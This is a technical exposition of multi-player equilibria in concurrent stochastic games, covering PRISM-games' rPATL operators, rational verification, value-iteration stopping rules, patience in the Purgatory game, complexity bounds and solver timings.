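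However, the truth of a formula can depend on ε. In the earlier one-shot game, each of two players starts with 1 and can defect, which earns the defector 0.01 and costs the other player 1. In an ε-equilibrium with ε up to 0.01, each player must defect with probability at least 1 − 100ε, so the highest possible total is 0.02 + 198ε. A formula requiring a total of at least 1 is therefore true for ε = 0.005 and false for ε = 0.004. PRISM-games avoids this problem in games with a fixed number of rounds by computing exact equilibria, but in longer games the result may be unreliable when the bound is close to the computed sum.

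### More than two coalitions

With only two coalitions, three robots with three different goals do not fit into one formula. Two of them have to share a goal, as in

⟨⟨robot1:robot2, robot3⟩⟩ max=? ( P[ F goal1 ] + P[ F (goal2 ∧ goal3) ] ),

where robots 2 and 3 act as one player and succeed only if both are at their goals at the same time. Kwiatkowska and colleagues later extended the operator to ⟨⟨C₁:…:Cₘ⟩⟩, with one goal for each coalition. Every player must belong to exactly one coalition, and the sum has m terms. The meaning is otherwise the same, with an equilibrium among m players instead of two.

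Their example is the public good game, repeated monthly, with a factor f that may rise or fall by 0.2 each month. The formula

⟨⟨investor1:investor2:investor3⟩⟩ max≥3 ( P[ F doubled1 ] + P[ F doubled2 ] + P[ F doubled3 ] )

means that the three investors have an equilibrium in which each is certain to double its money eventually. The label "doubled1" marks the states in which investor 1 has at least 20 euros, twice its starting capital.

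### Forced, possible or inevitable

Three questions about a goal are easy to confuse: whether a coalition can force it against everyone else, whether some equilibrium reaches it, and whether every equilibrium does. *Rational Verification for Probabilistic Systems* (Gutierrez, Hammond et al., 2021) describes a game in which the answers differ. A sender and a receiver both want a whole file to arrive, and they transfer it in n blocks. In each round, each player either communicates or stays idle. A block can get through only if both communicate, and even then the network may lose it. After any gap, they have to start again from the first block.

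| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Can the sender force delivery? | No | The receiver can stay idle |
| Does some equilibrium deliver the file with probability 1? | Yes | Both always communicate |
| Does every equilibrium do so? | No | If both always stay idle, neither can change anything alone |

Subgame perfection does not help here. The idle profile is an equilibrium from every state, because a player who starts communicating alone achieves nothing.

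If a player can force its own goal with probability 1, every equilibrium reaches that goal, since the player would otherwise switch to the strategy that forces it. For example, Gutierrez and colleagues describe servers that send messages to one another's inboxes and must read a message whenever their inbox is full. A server can resend a message until the other has read it, so every equilibrium delivers the messages. The converse fails in the signing game, where the first person cannot force the second to sign, yet both sign in the only subgame-perfect equilibrium. If all Nash equilibria count, signing is no longer guaranteed, because both may plan never to sign.

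An rPATL formula with one coalition expresses that the coalition can force the goal, and an equilibrium formula with "≥" expresses that some equilibrium reaches it. rPATL has no operator for "every equilibrium reaches the goal". That question belongs to rational verification, the study of which properties hold when all players act rationally. Gutierrez and colleagues call the two equilibrium questions E-Nash (some equilibrium) and A-Nash (every equilibrium). *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (2022) reduces E-Nash for certain games without chance to finding a path through a graph, and the tool EVE solves both problems for such games.

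The property in E-Nash and A-Nash need not be one of the players' goals. For example, a designer can ask whether two robots that care only about reaching their destinations have an equilibrium in which they never crash. An rPATL equilibrium formula bounds only the players' own goals, so the modeller would have to make avoiding crashes one of the robots' goals, which may change the equilibria. Gutierrez and colleagues consider only whether a goal has probability 1 (or, in a variant, more than 0), so a player who can raise its chances from 0.5 to 0.9 has no reason to deviate in their model, although it does in rPATL. *Rational verification with quantitative probabilistic goals* lets players maximise probabilities, and then no algorithm can decide in general whether some equilibrium without randomised choices satisfies a given formula with probability 1.

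Brice studies the case where the designer has already chosen a strategy for the system and wants to know whether it does well against every rational response. Brice considers it reasonable to demand a guarantee that a hospital lift will work however people behave, even if a child keeps pressing the same button. The same demand would be excessive for a self-driving car, because if every other driver might be conspiring to kill the passenger, the safest plan is to stay in the garage.

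A search for a single equilibrium can also check a property of every equilibrium. All equilibria give the system more than t exactly when no equilibrium gives it t or less. Brice therefore builds the system's strategy into the graph and looks for an equilibrium that gives the system at most t. This is a constrained existence problem, which asks whether there is an equilibrium where each player's payoff lies within that player's bounds.

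### Objections to equilibrium formulas

A bound on a sum can hold even if one player gets nothing. With two players, "max≥1" is true if one always succeeds and the other never does. In the three-car example, the welfare-optimal payoffs are (5, −5, 5). Kwiatkowska and colleagues add that an uneven split can give the losing players a motive to deviate. No player can gain by deviating alone from an equilibrium, but the losing players may prefer another equilibrium or agree to deviate together.

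What a bound on the sum guarantees each player depends on the quantity being summed. If m probabilities add up to at least x, each is at least x − (m − 1). A bound of 1.9 therefore guarantees each of two players at least 0.9, but guarantees nothing to any one of three players. If costs cannot be negative, an upper bound on their sum also limits each player's cost, so in the nested robot formula each robot's expected number of steps is at most 5. If rewards have no upper limit, a lower bound on their sum guarantees nothing to any individual player. The modeller can then look at the individual payoffs, choose the socially fair equilibrium, or give each player its own bound.

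Players may also not play the equilibrium that makes the formula true. The sender and the receiver may both stay idle, and a hunter who doubts that the others will take part does better to stay out of the stag hunt. When several equilibria are equally good, players can follow different ones. If each radio user follows the one in which it waits for the other, neither ever transmits.

PRISM-games can also return the equilibrium strategies. A designer who programs both robots can install them, and the equilibrium property then means that neither owner gains by reprogramming only their own robot. This works well for a communication protocol, but poorly for independent drivers or attackers, who receive no instructions. For them, a guarantee or a check of every equilibrium is safer, but may be too pessimistic.

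Some equilibria also depend on behaviour that nobody would expect, such as the drivers who would stop for ever to punish a queue-jumper. The logic excludes the plainest cases by requiring subgame perfection. But a stricter notion of rationality may leave no equilibrium at all, and then every claim about "all equilibria" is vacuously true. Brice calls this the temptation of chaos. In one of the thesis's examples, where payoffs are long-run averages, the system always gets 0, yet it passes the test of getting more than 1 against every rational response because the other players have no subgame-perfect equilibrium.

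Brice fixes this by using ε-equilibria with the smallest ε for which any exist. In the example, that ε is 1, and the system then passes only for thresholds below 0, as it should. rPATL also uses ε-equilibria but fixes ε in advance. Neither approach is needed in a stopping game, because an exact subgame-perfect equilibrium always exists.

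## Computing what one side can guarantee

To check a formula such as ⟨⟨robot1⟩⟩ P≥0.9 [ F goal1 ], PRISM-games computes a zero-sum value, the payoff that a coalition can guarantee when everyone else opposes it. Zero-sum values also limit the threats in an equilibrium, because if one player abandons the agreed plan, the others can hold that player's payoff down to its zero-sum value, but no lower. The algorithm for equilibria follows the same steps as the one described here, but solves a bimatrix game in each state instead of a matrix game.

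### Solving one state at a time

Suppose we already know the value V(s′) of every state s′ from the next round on. The current round in state s is then a one-shot game. If player 1 picks its i-th action and player 2 its j-th, player 1 can expect

zᵢⱼ = Σ δ(s, (aᵢ, bⱼ))(s′) · V(s′),

where the sum runs over all states s′. These numbers form a matrix game, and the value of that matrix game is the value of s. Kwiatkowska and colleagues find it by linear programming, which means maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints. The program maximises v subject to

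x₁z₁ⱼ + … + xₗzₗⱼ ≥ v for every action j of player 2,

where x₁, …, xₗ are the probabilities of player 1's actions, so they are at least 0 and add up to 1. The solution gives both the value and player 1's best mixture. A mirror-image linear program gives player 2's.

For the property "a until b within k steps", the program works backwards from the deadline. Let Vₙ(s) be the value of s with n steps left:

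- Vₙ(s) = 1 if b is true in s.
- Vₙ(s) = 0 if b is false and either a is false or n = 0.
- Otherwise, Vₙ(s) is the value of the matrix game whose entries use Vₙ₋₁.

Since the recursion stops after k steps, the result is exact. Take the radio game with q = 0.8, and suppose that user 2 only wants to stop user 1's message from getting through. With one round left, user 1 transmits and succeeds with probability at least 0.8. With two rounds left, user 1 faces this matrix:

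| | User 2 waits | User 2 transmits |
|---|---|---|
| **User 1 waits** | 0.8 | 1 |
| **User 1 transmits** | 1 | 0.8 |

Tossing a coin guarantees user 1 a probability of 0.9. With three rounds left, the top left entry rises to 0.9, user 1 transmits with probability 1/3, and the value is about 0.93. With n rounds left, the value is 1 − 0.2/n. A threat by user 2 to jam the channel is therefore weak when many rounds are left.

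The method needs only small changes for rewards over a fixed number of steps. For the total reward over k steps, V₀ is 0 in every state, and the program adds the rewards of the current state and joint action to each matrix entry. For the reward of the state reached after k steps, V₀ is each state's reward, and the matrix entries are the same as for reachability.

### The hide-or-run game

Without a step bound, the program computes V₁, V₂, V₃ and so on until the values seem to settle. For reachability, these values never fall as n grows, and they converge to the value of the unbounded game.

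They may converge slowly, as the game of the snowball and the road shows. The runner, now player 1, wants to get home dry, and the thrower has one snowball. If v is the value of still being behind cover in the next round, the matrix is:

| | Thrower throws | Thrower waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Runner runs** | 0 | 1 |
| **Runner hides** | 1 | v |

A runner who runs with probability p can expect 1 − p against a throw and p + (1 − p)v against a wait. The two are equal when p = (1 − v)/(2 − v), and the value of the matrix game is then 1/(2 − v). Starting from 0, value iteration produces 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, reaching n/(n + 1) after n rounds.

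With n rounds to play, each side has n + 1 plans: to act in one of the n rounds, or never to act. The runner fails only if both sides choose the same plan, and each side's best strategy is to choose uniformly at random, which gives these numbers.

The limit is 1, but as the previous section explained, no strategy guarantees success with probability 1. With v = 1, hiding earns 1 whatever the thrower does, so the best choice in the matrix is always to hide, but a runner who always hides never gets home. The strategy therefore has to come from a finite stage of the computation. For example, 1,000 steps of value iteration give the strategy of running with probability 1/1,001 in every round, which guarantees success with probability 1,000/1,001.

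PRISM-games stops iterating when successive values are close enough. In the hide-or-run game, round n changes the value by 1/(n(n + 1)). After about 1,000 rounds, the change is less than one millionth, but the error is still about one thousandth. Kwiatkowska and colleagues acknowledge that this test can't guarantee a given accuracy, even in Markov decision processes.

In the simple version of the game, a preliminary search of the graph avoids the problem by finding every state whose value is exactly 0 or 1. But if a runner who avoids the snowball still slips on the doorstep half the time, every value is halved, so the search no longer finds the answer. Value iteration then stops at about the same round, with an error of about 1/2,000.

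### Bounding the value from both sides

*Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* (Grobelna, Křetínský and Weininger, 2025) gave the first correct stopping rule for these games. The algorithm computes a second sequence of values that approaches the true value from above, and stops when the upper and lower values differ by less than ε in every state. Since the true value lies between them, the error is less than ε.

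The obvious upper sequence starts at 1 in every state from which player 1 has any chance and repeats the same matrix computation. This can get stuck. In an example from the paper, the runner may slip on the road. If the thrower waits, a runner who runs gets home with probability 1/3, falls and gets wet with probability 1/3, and otherwise stays behind cover:

| | Thrower throws | Thrower waits |
|---|---|---|
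| **Runner runs** | 0 | 1/3 + v/3 |
| **Runner hides** | 1 | v |

The value is 1/2, because a runner the thrower leaves alone is as likely to fall as to get home. Value iteration from below gives 0, 0.25, 0.36 and so on, approaching 0.5. Value iteration from above starts at 1 and stays there, because hiding seems to earn 1 in both columns. For any v between 1/2 and 1, hiding is at least as good as running in both columns and the value of the matrix is v, so value iteration leaves v unchanged. Only the smallest number in this range is correct. The radio users who both wait forever, each expecting a payoff of 1, make the same mistake.

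Grobelna and colleagues trace the problem to end components, which are sets of states where the players together can keep play forever and reach any state from any other. An end component causes trouble if, in each of its states, player 1's best choice in the matrix lets player 2 keep play inside and looks better than any choice that guarantees a chance of leaving. The algorithm then lowers the upper bound to the best value player 1 can get by leaving, which the paper calls deflating.

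In the example, the runner almost always hides, and the thrower's best reply is to wait. The runner leaves by running with a tiny probability, so leaving is worth 1/3 + U/3, where U is the current upper bound. The bound falls from 1 to 2/3, then to 5/9 and 14/27, and its distance from 1/2 shrinks by a factor of 3 each round. After nine rounds, the upper and lower bounds are less than 0.01 apart.

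An end component with several states may have several exits, and player 1 may not be able to force play to the best one. In another example from the paper, three states have exits worth 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9. The algorithm lowers all three bounds to 0.9 and sets aside the state with that exit. It then lowers the other two bounds to 0.7, sets aside the state with the 0.7 exit, and lowers the last bound to 0.2.

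A stopping rule from 2009 used supposed upper bounds that could fall below the true value. Another, from 2019, did not always converge because it looked at single actions to judge whether player 1 leaves an end component, which in a concurrent game depends on the mixture of actions. Player 1 can leave with any strategy that plays "run" with positive probability, but the strategies with the best guarantees play it less and less often, and their limit never plays it.

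In a stopping game, the upper sequence converges without deflating, because play can stay forever only in terminal states, where the payoff is already known.

The new rule makes the result reliable, but the lower bounds rise no faster than before. In the plain hide-or-run game, an accuracy of one millionth still takes a million rounds. The rule covers reachability and its opposite, staying within a set of safe states, but not expected rewards. The paper leaves an efficient implementation in PRISM-games to future work.

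### Rewards until a target

For the expected reward until a target, a round of value iteration can again leave several values unchanged, but now the largest of them is correct. Suppose that only the side minimising the reward has a choice. It can finish with a reward of 5 or stay where it is with a reward of 0. Never finishing counts as an infinite reward, so the correct value is 5. But each round of value iteration replaces the current value v with the smaller of 5 and v, so if it starts from 0, it stays at 0.

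Kwiatkowska and colleagues therefore run value iteration twice, after setting aside the states whose value is infinite. Target states have value 0. In every other state, each entry of the matrix is the reward for the current round plus the expected value of the next state.

1. The first pass replaces every reward of 0 by a small positive number γ. Staying now costs something, and the values converge to upper bounds on the true ones.
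2. The second pass restores the original rewards and starts from these upper bounds.

In the example, with γ = 1, the values in the first pass are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The second pass starts at 5 and stays there.

The choice of γ affects how long each pass takes. With γ = 0.01, the first pass would need 500 rounds in this example, but a large γ can slow the second pass. Suppose a state has reward 0, and play moves from it to the target with probability 1/10 in each round and otherwise stays. Its true value is 0, but the first pass gives it a value of 10γ, and each round of the second pass reduces the value by only a tenth. With γ = 1, the second pass takes 44 rounds to bring the value below 0.1.

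### Strategies with tiny probabilities

A player who has to make several decisions in a row, each like the runner's, may need far smaller probabilities than the runner does. Researchers measure this by a strategy's patience, which is 1 divided by the smallest positive probability it uses.

*The complexity of solving reachability games using value and strategy iteration* (Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Miltersen, 2010) studies a game called Purgatory. In each round, Lucifer hides a number from 1 to m and Dante tries to guess it. Dante wins after N correct guesses in a row. If a guess is too low, he starts over, and if it is too high, he loses. For N = 1 and m = 2, this is the hide-or-run game, where guessing 1 is hiding and guessing 2 is running. The value is 1 for every N and m.

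Suppose m is 2 and Dante wants to lose with probability at most ε. Let pᵢ be the probability that Dante's i-th guess is 2. Lucifer can hide a 1 at guess i and a 2 at every other guess. Each time Dante reaches guess i, the probability of losing there is pᵢ, and the probability of winning without going back is (1 − pᵢ) · pᵢ₊₁ · … · p_N. For Dante to win much more often than lose, pᵢ must be no larger than about

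ε · pᵢ₊₁ · … · p_N.

The probability for the last guess can therefore be about ε, but the one before it must be about ε², the one before that ε⁴, then ε⁸ and so on. The probability for the first guess is about ε^(2^(N−1)), which is doubly exponentially small in the number of guesses N. With N = 7 and ε = 0.1, it is below 10⁻⁶². Hansen and colleagues estimate that writing down a strategy that wins with probability above 0.9 takes roughly 64 decimal digits of precision.

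They also ran strategy iteration on this seven-guess game. This algorithm keeps a strategy for player 1, computes the opponent's best reply, and uses the result to improve the strategy in each state. These were the probabilities of winning that its strategies guaranteed from the start:

| Rounds of strategy iteration | Guaranteed probability |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.102 |
| 10,000 | 0.134 |
| 100,000 | 0.165 |
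| 1 million | 0.194 |
| 100 million | 0.248 |

At that point, the computer's arithmetic was no longer precise enough to represent the strategies. Between rounds 10,000 and 100,000, the probability rose by about 0.0000003 per round, so a test for small changes would show it as settled, although the true value is 1.

After n rounds, value iteration gives the exact value of the game in which Dante has n guesses, and strategy iteration gives a value at least as high. So even with 100 million guesses, Dante cannot guarantee a win with probability above 0.248. A value of 1 in the unbounded game is therefore a poor guide to what a real player could achieve, and a modeller would learn more by limiting the number of steps.

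In the worst case, both algorithms need a number of rounds that is doubly exponential in the number of states. Even in a game with a single state, they can need exponentially many rounds in the number of actions. For example, with one guess and five numbers, value iteration needs more than 700 rounds to bring the error below 0.1. Convergence is faster in stopping games, where the bound (1 − pᴺ)ᵏ from the section on terminal states gives a number of rounds that is only exponential in the number of states.

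Players with separate goals may also need to use tiny probabilities. *Strategy Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games with Safety and Reachability Objectives* (2015) shows that ε-Nash equilibria may require doubly exponential patience even if only one player wants to reach a target. If all players only want to stay in safe states, exponential patience is enough.

### How hard the value is to compute

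Asadi and Chatterjee distinguish three problems. The approximation problem is to compute the value to within a given error ε. The gap problem is to decide whether the value is at least α + ε or at most α − ε, where any answer is acceptable if the value lies in between. The exact problem is to decide whether the value is at least α. Their results of November 2026 improve the known bounds for all three, both for reachability and for long-run average rewards:

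| Problem | Earlier upper bound | New upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| **Approximation** | TFNP with an NP oracle | TFNP |
| **Gap** | NP and coNP, both with an NP oracle | NP and coNP |
| **Exact, reachability** | co-∃ℝ | ∃ℝ and co-∃ℝ |
| **Exact, long-run average** | PSPACE | ∃ℝ and co-∃ℝ |

A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a program can check in polynomial time, and in coNP if every "no" answer has one. TFNP contains problems that ask for a solution instead of a yes or no, where a solution always exists and such a certificate shows that it is correct. An NP oracle is a hypothetical subroutine that solves any problem in NP in one step.

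A problem is in ∃ℝ if we can quickly translate it into the question of whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. The class co-∃ℝ is defined in the same way, except that the question is whether the system has no solution. PSPACE, the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, contains both.

A natural certificate for a value is a pair of nearly optimal strategies, one for each side, but their probabilities may have exponentially many digits. In 2013, Frederiksen and Miltersen wrote such strategies compactly as floating-point numbers, but checking them still required an NP oracle. The difficulty is exact arithmetic. For example, 2⁻¹ and 2^(−2ⁿ) are both short as floating-point numbers, but their difference has 2ⁿ − 1 significant binary digits. Asadi and Chatterjee write each number as a sum of a few signed powers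 of 2, so this difference has only two terms. They can add, subtract, multiply and compare such numbers exactly in polynomial time.

The new certificate also includes lower and upper bounds on each state's value when one side's strategy is fixed and the other side replies as well as it can. A program checks these bounds with one round of value iteration. If no lower bound falls and no upper bound rises, the bounds are correct.

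In the undiscounted game, this check would accept false bounds. A runner who always hides never gets home, but a lower bound of 1 for this runner would pass. Asadi and Chatterjee therefore first replace the game with a discounted one whose values are almost the same. There, any positive lower bound L for this runner fails the check, because waiting reduces it to λL, where λ < 1 is the discount factor. The hardest part of the proof was showing that short bounds that pass the check always exist, even though λ is doubly exponentially close to 1.

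A short certificate for a value does not give a fast way to find the value. Approximating it is at least as hard as solving turn-based games, and researchers know no polynomial-time algorithm for either problem.

The exact problem is probably harder. Asadi and Chatterjee show that it is at least as hard as PosSLP, which asks whether a program of additions, subtractions and multiplications, starting from 0 and 1, computes a positive integer. Such a program can produce integers with exponentially many digits, so running it may take exponential time. The earlier lower bound used the problem of comparing sums of square roots, which reduces to PosSLP, and nobody knows whether it is in NP.

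The proof turns each step of the program into states of a game. The central construction is a state that multiplies x and y. When two other states have values (1 + x)/2 and (1 + y)/2, this state has value 1/2 + xy/16, because both players have to randomise there. The last step is to decide whether the value of one state is at least 1/2, which is difficult because the value may be doubly exponentially close to 1/2. Approximation avoids this difficulty because it allows an error.

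The hardness result holds even for games without chance in which each player has two actions and every play ends in one of two terminal states. So requiring play to end does not make the exact problem easy. Checking an rPATL formula with a bound, such as ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ P≥0.5 [ F goal ], requires solving the exact problem, whereas a numerical query can be answered with an approximation.

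## Computing an equilibrium state by state

When two players have separate goals, each state has a pair of payoffs instead of a single value, and the pair depends on which equilibrium the players choose. PRISM-games still works backwards, but it solves a bimatrix game in each state and keeps the payoffs of one equilibrium. If the number of steps is bounded, the result is exact. Otherwise, the program repeats the computation until the payoffs seem to settle, and in some games they never do, even if play is certain to end.

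### One bimatrix game for each state

The program builds the matrix entries as it does for zero-sum values, but separately for each player. If V¹(s′) and V²(s′) are the payoffs of players 1 and 2 from state s′ in the next round, the entries for state s are

z¹ᵢⱼ = Σ δ(s, (aᵢ, bⱼ))(s′) · V¹(s′) and z²ᵢⱼ = Σ δ(s, (aᵢ, bⱼ))(s′) · V²(s′),

where the sums run over all states s′. These numbers form a bimatrix game. The program finds its equilibria, selects one with the highest sum, and uses its payoffs as V¹(s) and V²(s) one step earlier. If the payoffs are costs, it negates them first and negates the result afterwards.

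Take the radio game with q = 0.8, and suppose that each user wants its own message to get through before a deadline. With one round left, both users transmit, because waiting gives 0, and each succeeds with probability 0.8. With two rounds left, the game is:

| | User 2 waits | User 2 transmits |
|---|---|---|
| **User 1 waits** | 0.8, 0.8 | 1, 1 |
| **User 1 transmits** | 1, 1 | 0.8, 0.8 |

If both users wait, they move to the situation with one round left. If one transmits alone, the other can transmit safely in the last round. The game has three equilibria: user 1 goes first, user 2 goes first, or each tosses a coin to decide whether to transmit. The first two give each user 1 and the third gives each 0.9, so the program keeps (1, 1).

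With three rounds left, it is also an equilibrium for both users to wait, since they can still expect (1, 1) afterwards. This is harmless when there is a deadline, because the program stores a separate choice for each state and number of remaining rounds, and one user will transmit when two rounds are left.

### When one player's outcome is settled

Once user 1's message has got through, nothing can change user 1's payoff. The program then stops solving bimatrix games and treats both players as a single player who maximises user 2's payoff, which is a Markov decision process. Suppose player 1 wants "a₁ until b₁" and player 2 wants "a₂ until b₂", both within n steps. The recursion is:

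| Situation in state s | Payoffs Vₙ(s) |
|---|---|
| Both outcomes are settled | 1 for each player who has succeeded, 0 for each who has failed |
| Only player 1's outcome is settled | player 1's 1 or 0, and the highest probability of success for player 2 if both players work towards it |
| Only player 2's outcome is settled | the same with the players exchanged |
| Neither is settled and n = 0 | 0, 0 |
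| Neither is settled and n > 0 | the best equilibrium of the bimatrix game built from Vₙ₋₁ |

Kwiatkowska and colleagues justify the switch by arguing that the player whose outcome is settled is indifferent to what happens next, and that the other player does best when both players act in its interest. Full cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium has a higher sum.

An indifferent player has no reason to help the others. Suppose a robot that has reached its goal is blocking a corridor that another robot needs. In the computed equilibrium, it steps aside, although staying put is just as good for it. A modeller who doubts that players will help after reaching their goals can remove their later actions from the model.

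The strategies also need one bit of memory to record that the switch has happened, because the state may not show that a robot has visited its goal and moved on.

If the two players have different deadlines, only one still has something to gain after the earlier deadline. With deadlines of 3 and 10 rounds, the program therefore first solves a Markov decision process for the last seven rounds, then works backward through bimatrix games for the first three.

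The program needs only small changes to handle rewards. For the total over k steps, it starts from (0, 0) and adds each player's reward for the current round to the matrix entries. For the reward until a target, once one player reaches its target, that player collects nothing more, and the other receives the highest expected reward the two can achieve together.

### One deadline and one open-ended goal

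When only one player has a deadline, the program adds a step counter to each state and runs the method for goals without deadlines on the larger graph. If player 1 has a deadline of k steps, the counter runs from 0 to k + 1 and then stays there, and player 1's target label applies only while the counter is at most k.

This can make the graph much larger. In one of Kwiatkowska and colleagues' models, two robots cross an 8-by-8 grid, and only one has a deadline. The original game has 3,970 states. With a deadline of 8 steps, the new game has 36,773 states and the computation takes 83 seconds. With 16 steps, it has 67,525 states and takes almost an hour.

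### Finding every equilibrium of a bimatrix game

The program first finds the equilibria, then selects the one with the highest sum. It finds them using labelled polytopes, a method based on the fact that every action in an equilibrium is either unused or a best reply.

In the stag hunt, for example, the lone hunter has actions 1 (stay out) and 2 (cooperate), and the pair has actions 3 (neither cooperates), 4 (one does) and 5 (both do). A strategy's labels are the numbers of the player's own actions that it never uses and of the opponent's actions that are best replies to it. Two strategies, one for each side, form an equilibrium exactly when their labels together include all five numbers.

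If the lone hunter cooperates with probability x, the pair expects 4 from action 3, 2 + 4x from action 4, and 9x from action 5. Action 3 is a best reply up to x = 4/9 and action 5 from there on. Action 4 is never a best reply, so the pair cannot use it in an equilibrium. The three equilibria are:

| Lone hunter cooperates with probability | Labels | The pair's strategy | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
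| 0 | 2, 3 | none cooperates | 1, 4, 5 |
| 4/9 | 3, 5 | both cooperate with probability 1/3, otherwise none | 1, 2, 4 |
| 1 | 1, 5 | both cooperate | 2, 3, 4 |

PRISM-games writes the labelling condition as a formula and passes it to an SMT solver, a program that searches for numbers satisfying a mixture of logical conditions and inequalities. Each solution is an equilibrium. After finding one, PRISM-games excludes its combination of supports (the sets of actions that the players use with positive probability) and calls the solver again, until no solution is left.

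With n actions each, the players have (2ⁿ − 1)² combinations of supports. For 16 actions, this is more than 4.2 billion. Kwiatkowska and colleagues timed two solvers, Yices and Z3, on standard families of one-shot games, with a limit of two hours:

| Family of games | Actions per player | Equilibria | Yices | Z3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random payoffs | 12 | 27 | 46 s | 422 s |
| Random payoffs | 16 | 81 | 2,370 s | over 2 hours |
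| Majority voting | 16 | 61,441 | 533 s | 2,386 s |
| Dispersion (players prefer to choose differently) | 12 | 523,251 | 6,368 s | over 2 hours |

The number of equilibria alone doesn't explain the times, since Yices took four times as long on the random game with 81 equilibria as on the voting game with 61,441. Within one family, though, the number can matter a lot. When the entries of the 12-action dispersion game are costs, the game has 4,095 equilibria and Yices took 6 seconds.

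Many of these equilibria arise because players are indifferent between actions. Suppose player 1 gets 1 if player 2 chooses b₁ and 0 if player 2 chooses b₂, while player 2 gets 2 if player 1 chooses a₁ and 4 if player 1 chooses a₂. Neither player can affect its own payoff, so every profile is an equilibrium, and all nine combinations of supports contain one. Deleting a₂ because a₁ is equally good for player 1 would remove the best equilibrium, which has payoffs (1, 4). The program can therefore delete an action only if another is strictly better, which rules out fewer actions.

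Equilibria are harder to compute with three or more players because the conditions are nonlinear. A player's expected payoff from an action is linear in the probabilities of a single opponent, but with two opponents it contains products of their probabilities. Kwiatkowska and colleagues therefore go through the combinations of supports one at a time. The SMT solver discards those that cannot contain an equilibrium, and the nonlinear optimiser IPOPT searches the rest for the highest sum of payoffs. IPOPT generally guarantees only a local optimum, so the result is less certain than with two players.

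### Correlated equilibria by linear programming

Correlated equilibria are easier to compute because the unknowns are the probabilities p(a) of whole joint actions. The conditions that nobody gains by disobeying, given earlier, are linear in these probabilities for any number of players. To find the highest total, the program maximises

Σₐ p(a) · [u₁(a) + … + uₙ(a)]

subject to those conditions, with the p(a) at least 0 and adding up to 1. It doesn't have to enumerate supports or equilibria.

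For the three cars at the intersection, this linear program has 8 variables, one for each joint action. It has 15 constraints: 6 that ensure no car gains by disobeying, 8 that keep each probability between 0 and 1, and 1 for their sum. With eight players and three actions each, the program would have 6,561 variables. Its size grows exponentially with the number of players, but so does the size of the payoff table.

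Kwiatkowska and colleagues compared the times on one-shot games, with a limit of 30 minutes:

| Players | Actions per player | Combinations of supports | Best Nash equilibrium | Best correlated equilibrium | Fairest correlated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1,046,529 | 5.8 s | 0.07 s | 0.7 s |
| 3 | 4 | 3,375 | 598.5 s | 0.08 s | 2.9 s |
| 8 | 3 | 5,764,801 | over 30 min | 22.8 s | over 30 min |
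| 10 | 2 | 59,049 | over 30 min | 1.2 s | over 30 min |

Computing the fairest equilibrium takes longer partly because the problem defines the highest and lowest payoffs with "if … then" conditions. A linear solver does not accept these, so the problem was solved with Z3. The conditions can be avoided by requiring M to be at least every player's payoff and m to be at most every player's payoff, then minimising M − m. This gives the same answer, and all the constraints are linear.

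On a graph, the program solves one such problem per state and step in place of the bimatrix game.

### Time and size for whole models

In real models, each player usually has only a few actions in each state, so the individual bimatrix games are small. The difficulty is that the program has to solve one for almost every state in every round. These are some of the times that Kwiatkowska and colleagues measured for equilibrium properties in 2020:

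| Model | States | Average actions per player | Rounds | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three users of a shared channel, expected time to send | 3,334,681 | 1.00 and 1.00 | 256 | 47 min |
| Robots on a 24-by-24 grid, 24 steps | 330,626 | 2.84 and 2.84 | 24 | 29 min |
| Robots on a 16-by-16 grid, expected steps | 65,026 | 2.84 and 2.84 | 28 | 55 min |

The channel model has fifty times as many states as the smaller grid but takes less time, because its players have only one possible action in most states and there is little to solve. The paper concludes that when players have a choice of actions in almost every state, two hours are enough only for models with tens of thousands of states. However, its 24-by-24 grid shows that a step bound can raise this limit to hundreds of thousands.

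In January 2026, He and Parker published newer timings, measured on an Apple M1 processor. Checking a property of two robots on a 12-by-12 grid with 12 steps took 8.6 seconds, compared with 12 seconds in 2020. Checking the same property took 48 minutes when the transition probabilities were known only to within 0.01. In that case, the program must also check that each candidate profile remains an equilibrium for all probabilities within the intervals. This takes an extra computation for each player, and sometimes no candidate passes.

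### Value iteration on the stop-or-continue game

For goals without a step bound, the program again uses value iteration. It returns the strategies from the last iteration, which the players use in every round of play. This works only if the payoffs converge.

They do not settle in the game where two players alternate and each would like the other to stop. Stopping gives the player who stops 1/4 and the other 3/4. The payoffs in each round are:

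| Rounds computed | Player 1 to move | Player 2 to move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4, 3/4 | 3/4, 1/4 |
| 2 | 3/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 3/4 |
| 3 | 1/4, 3/4 | 3/4, 1/4 |
| 4 | 3/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 3/4 |

With one move left, the player to move stops, because otherwise both get 0. With two moves left, the player to move continues and leaves the other to stop. With three moves left, the player to move would also move last, and so can expect only 1/4. Whoever would move last gets the lower payoff, and each additional round switches who that is.

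For four rounds with player 2 to move, Kwiatkowska and colleagues give (3/4, 1/4), which appears to be a misprint.

The example also shows a weakness in the test for stopping the computation. PRISM-games compares the sum of the payoffs from one round to the next, not the individual payoffs, because several pairs can have the same best sum. Here the sum is 1 in every round, so the test would succeed after the second round, in which both players continue. If they always continue, both get 0, although the reported sum is 1.

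### A stopping game in which the payoffs still alternate

Assumption 2 excludes this game because play can go on forever, but ruling out endless play does not remove the alternation. Suppose that each time a player continues, the game ends with probability 0.2 and both players get 0. Play then ends with probability 1 whatever the players do, and the game satisfies Assumption 2 if we label the states in which a player has lost, as described in the section on terminal states.

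The payoffs are easy to work out by hand:

| Rounds computed | Player 1 to move | Player 2 to move | Best action for the player to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.75, 0.25 | stop |
| 2 | 0.6, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.6 | continue |
| 3 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.75, 0.25 | stop |
| 4 | 0.6, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.6 | continue |

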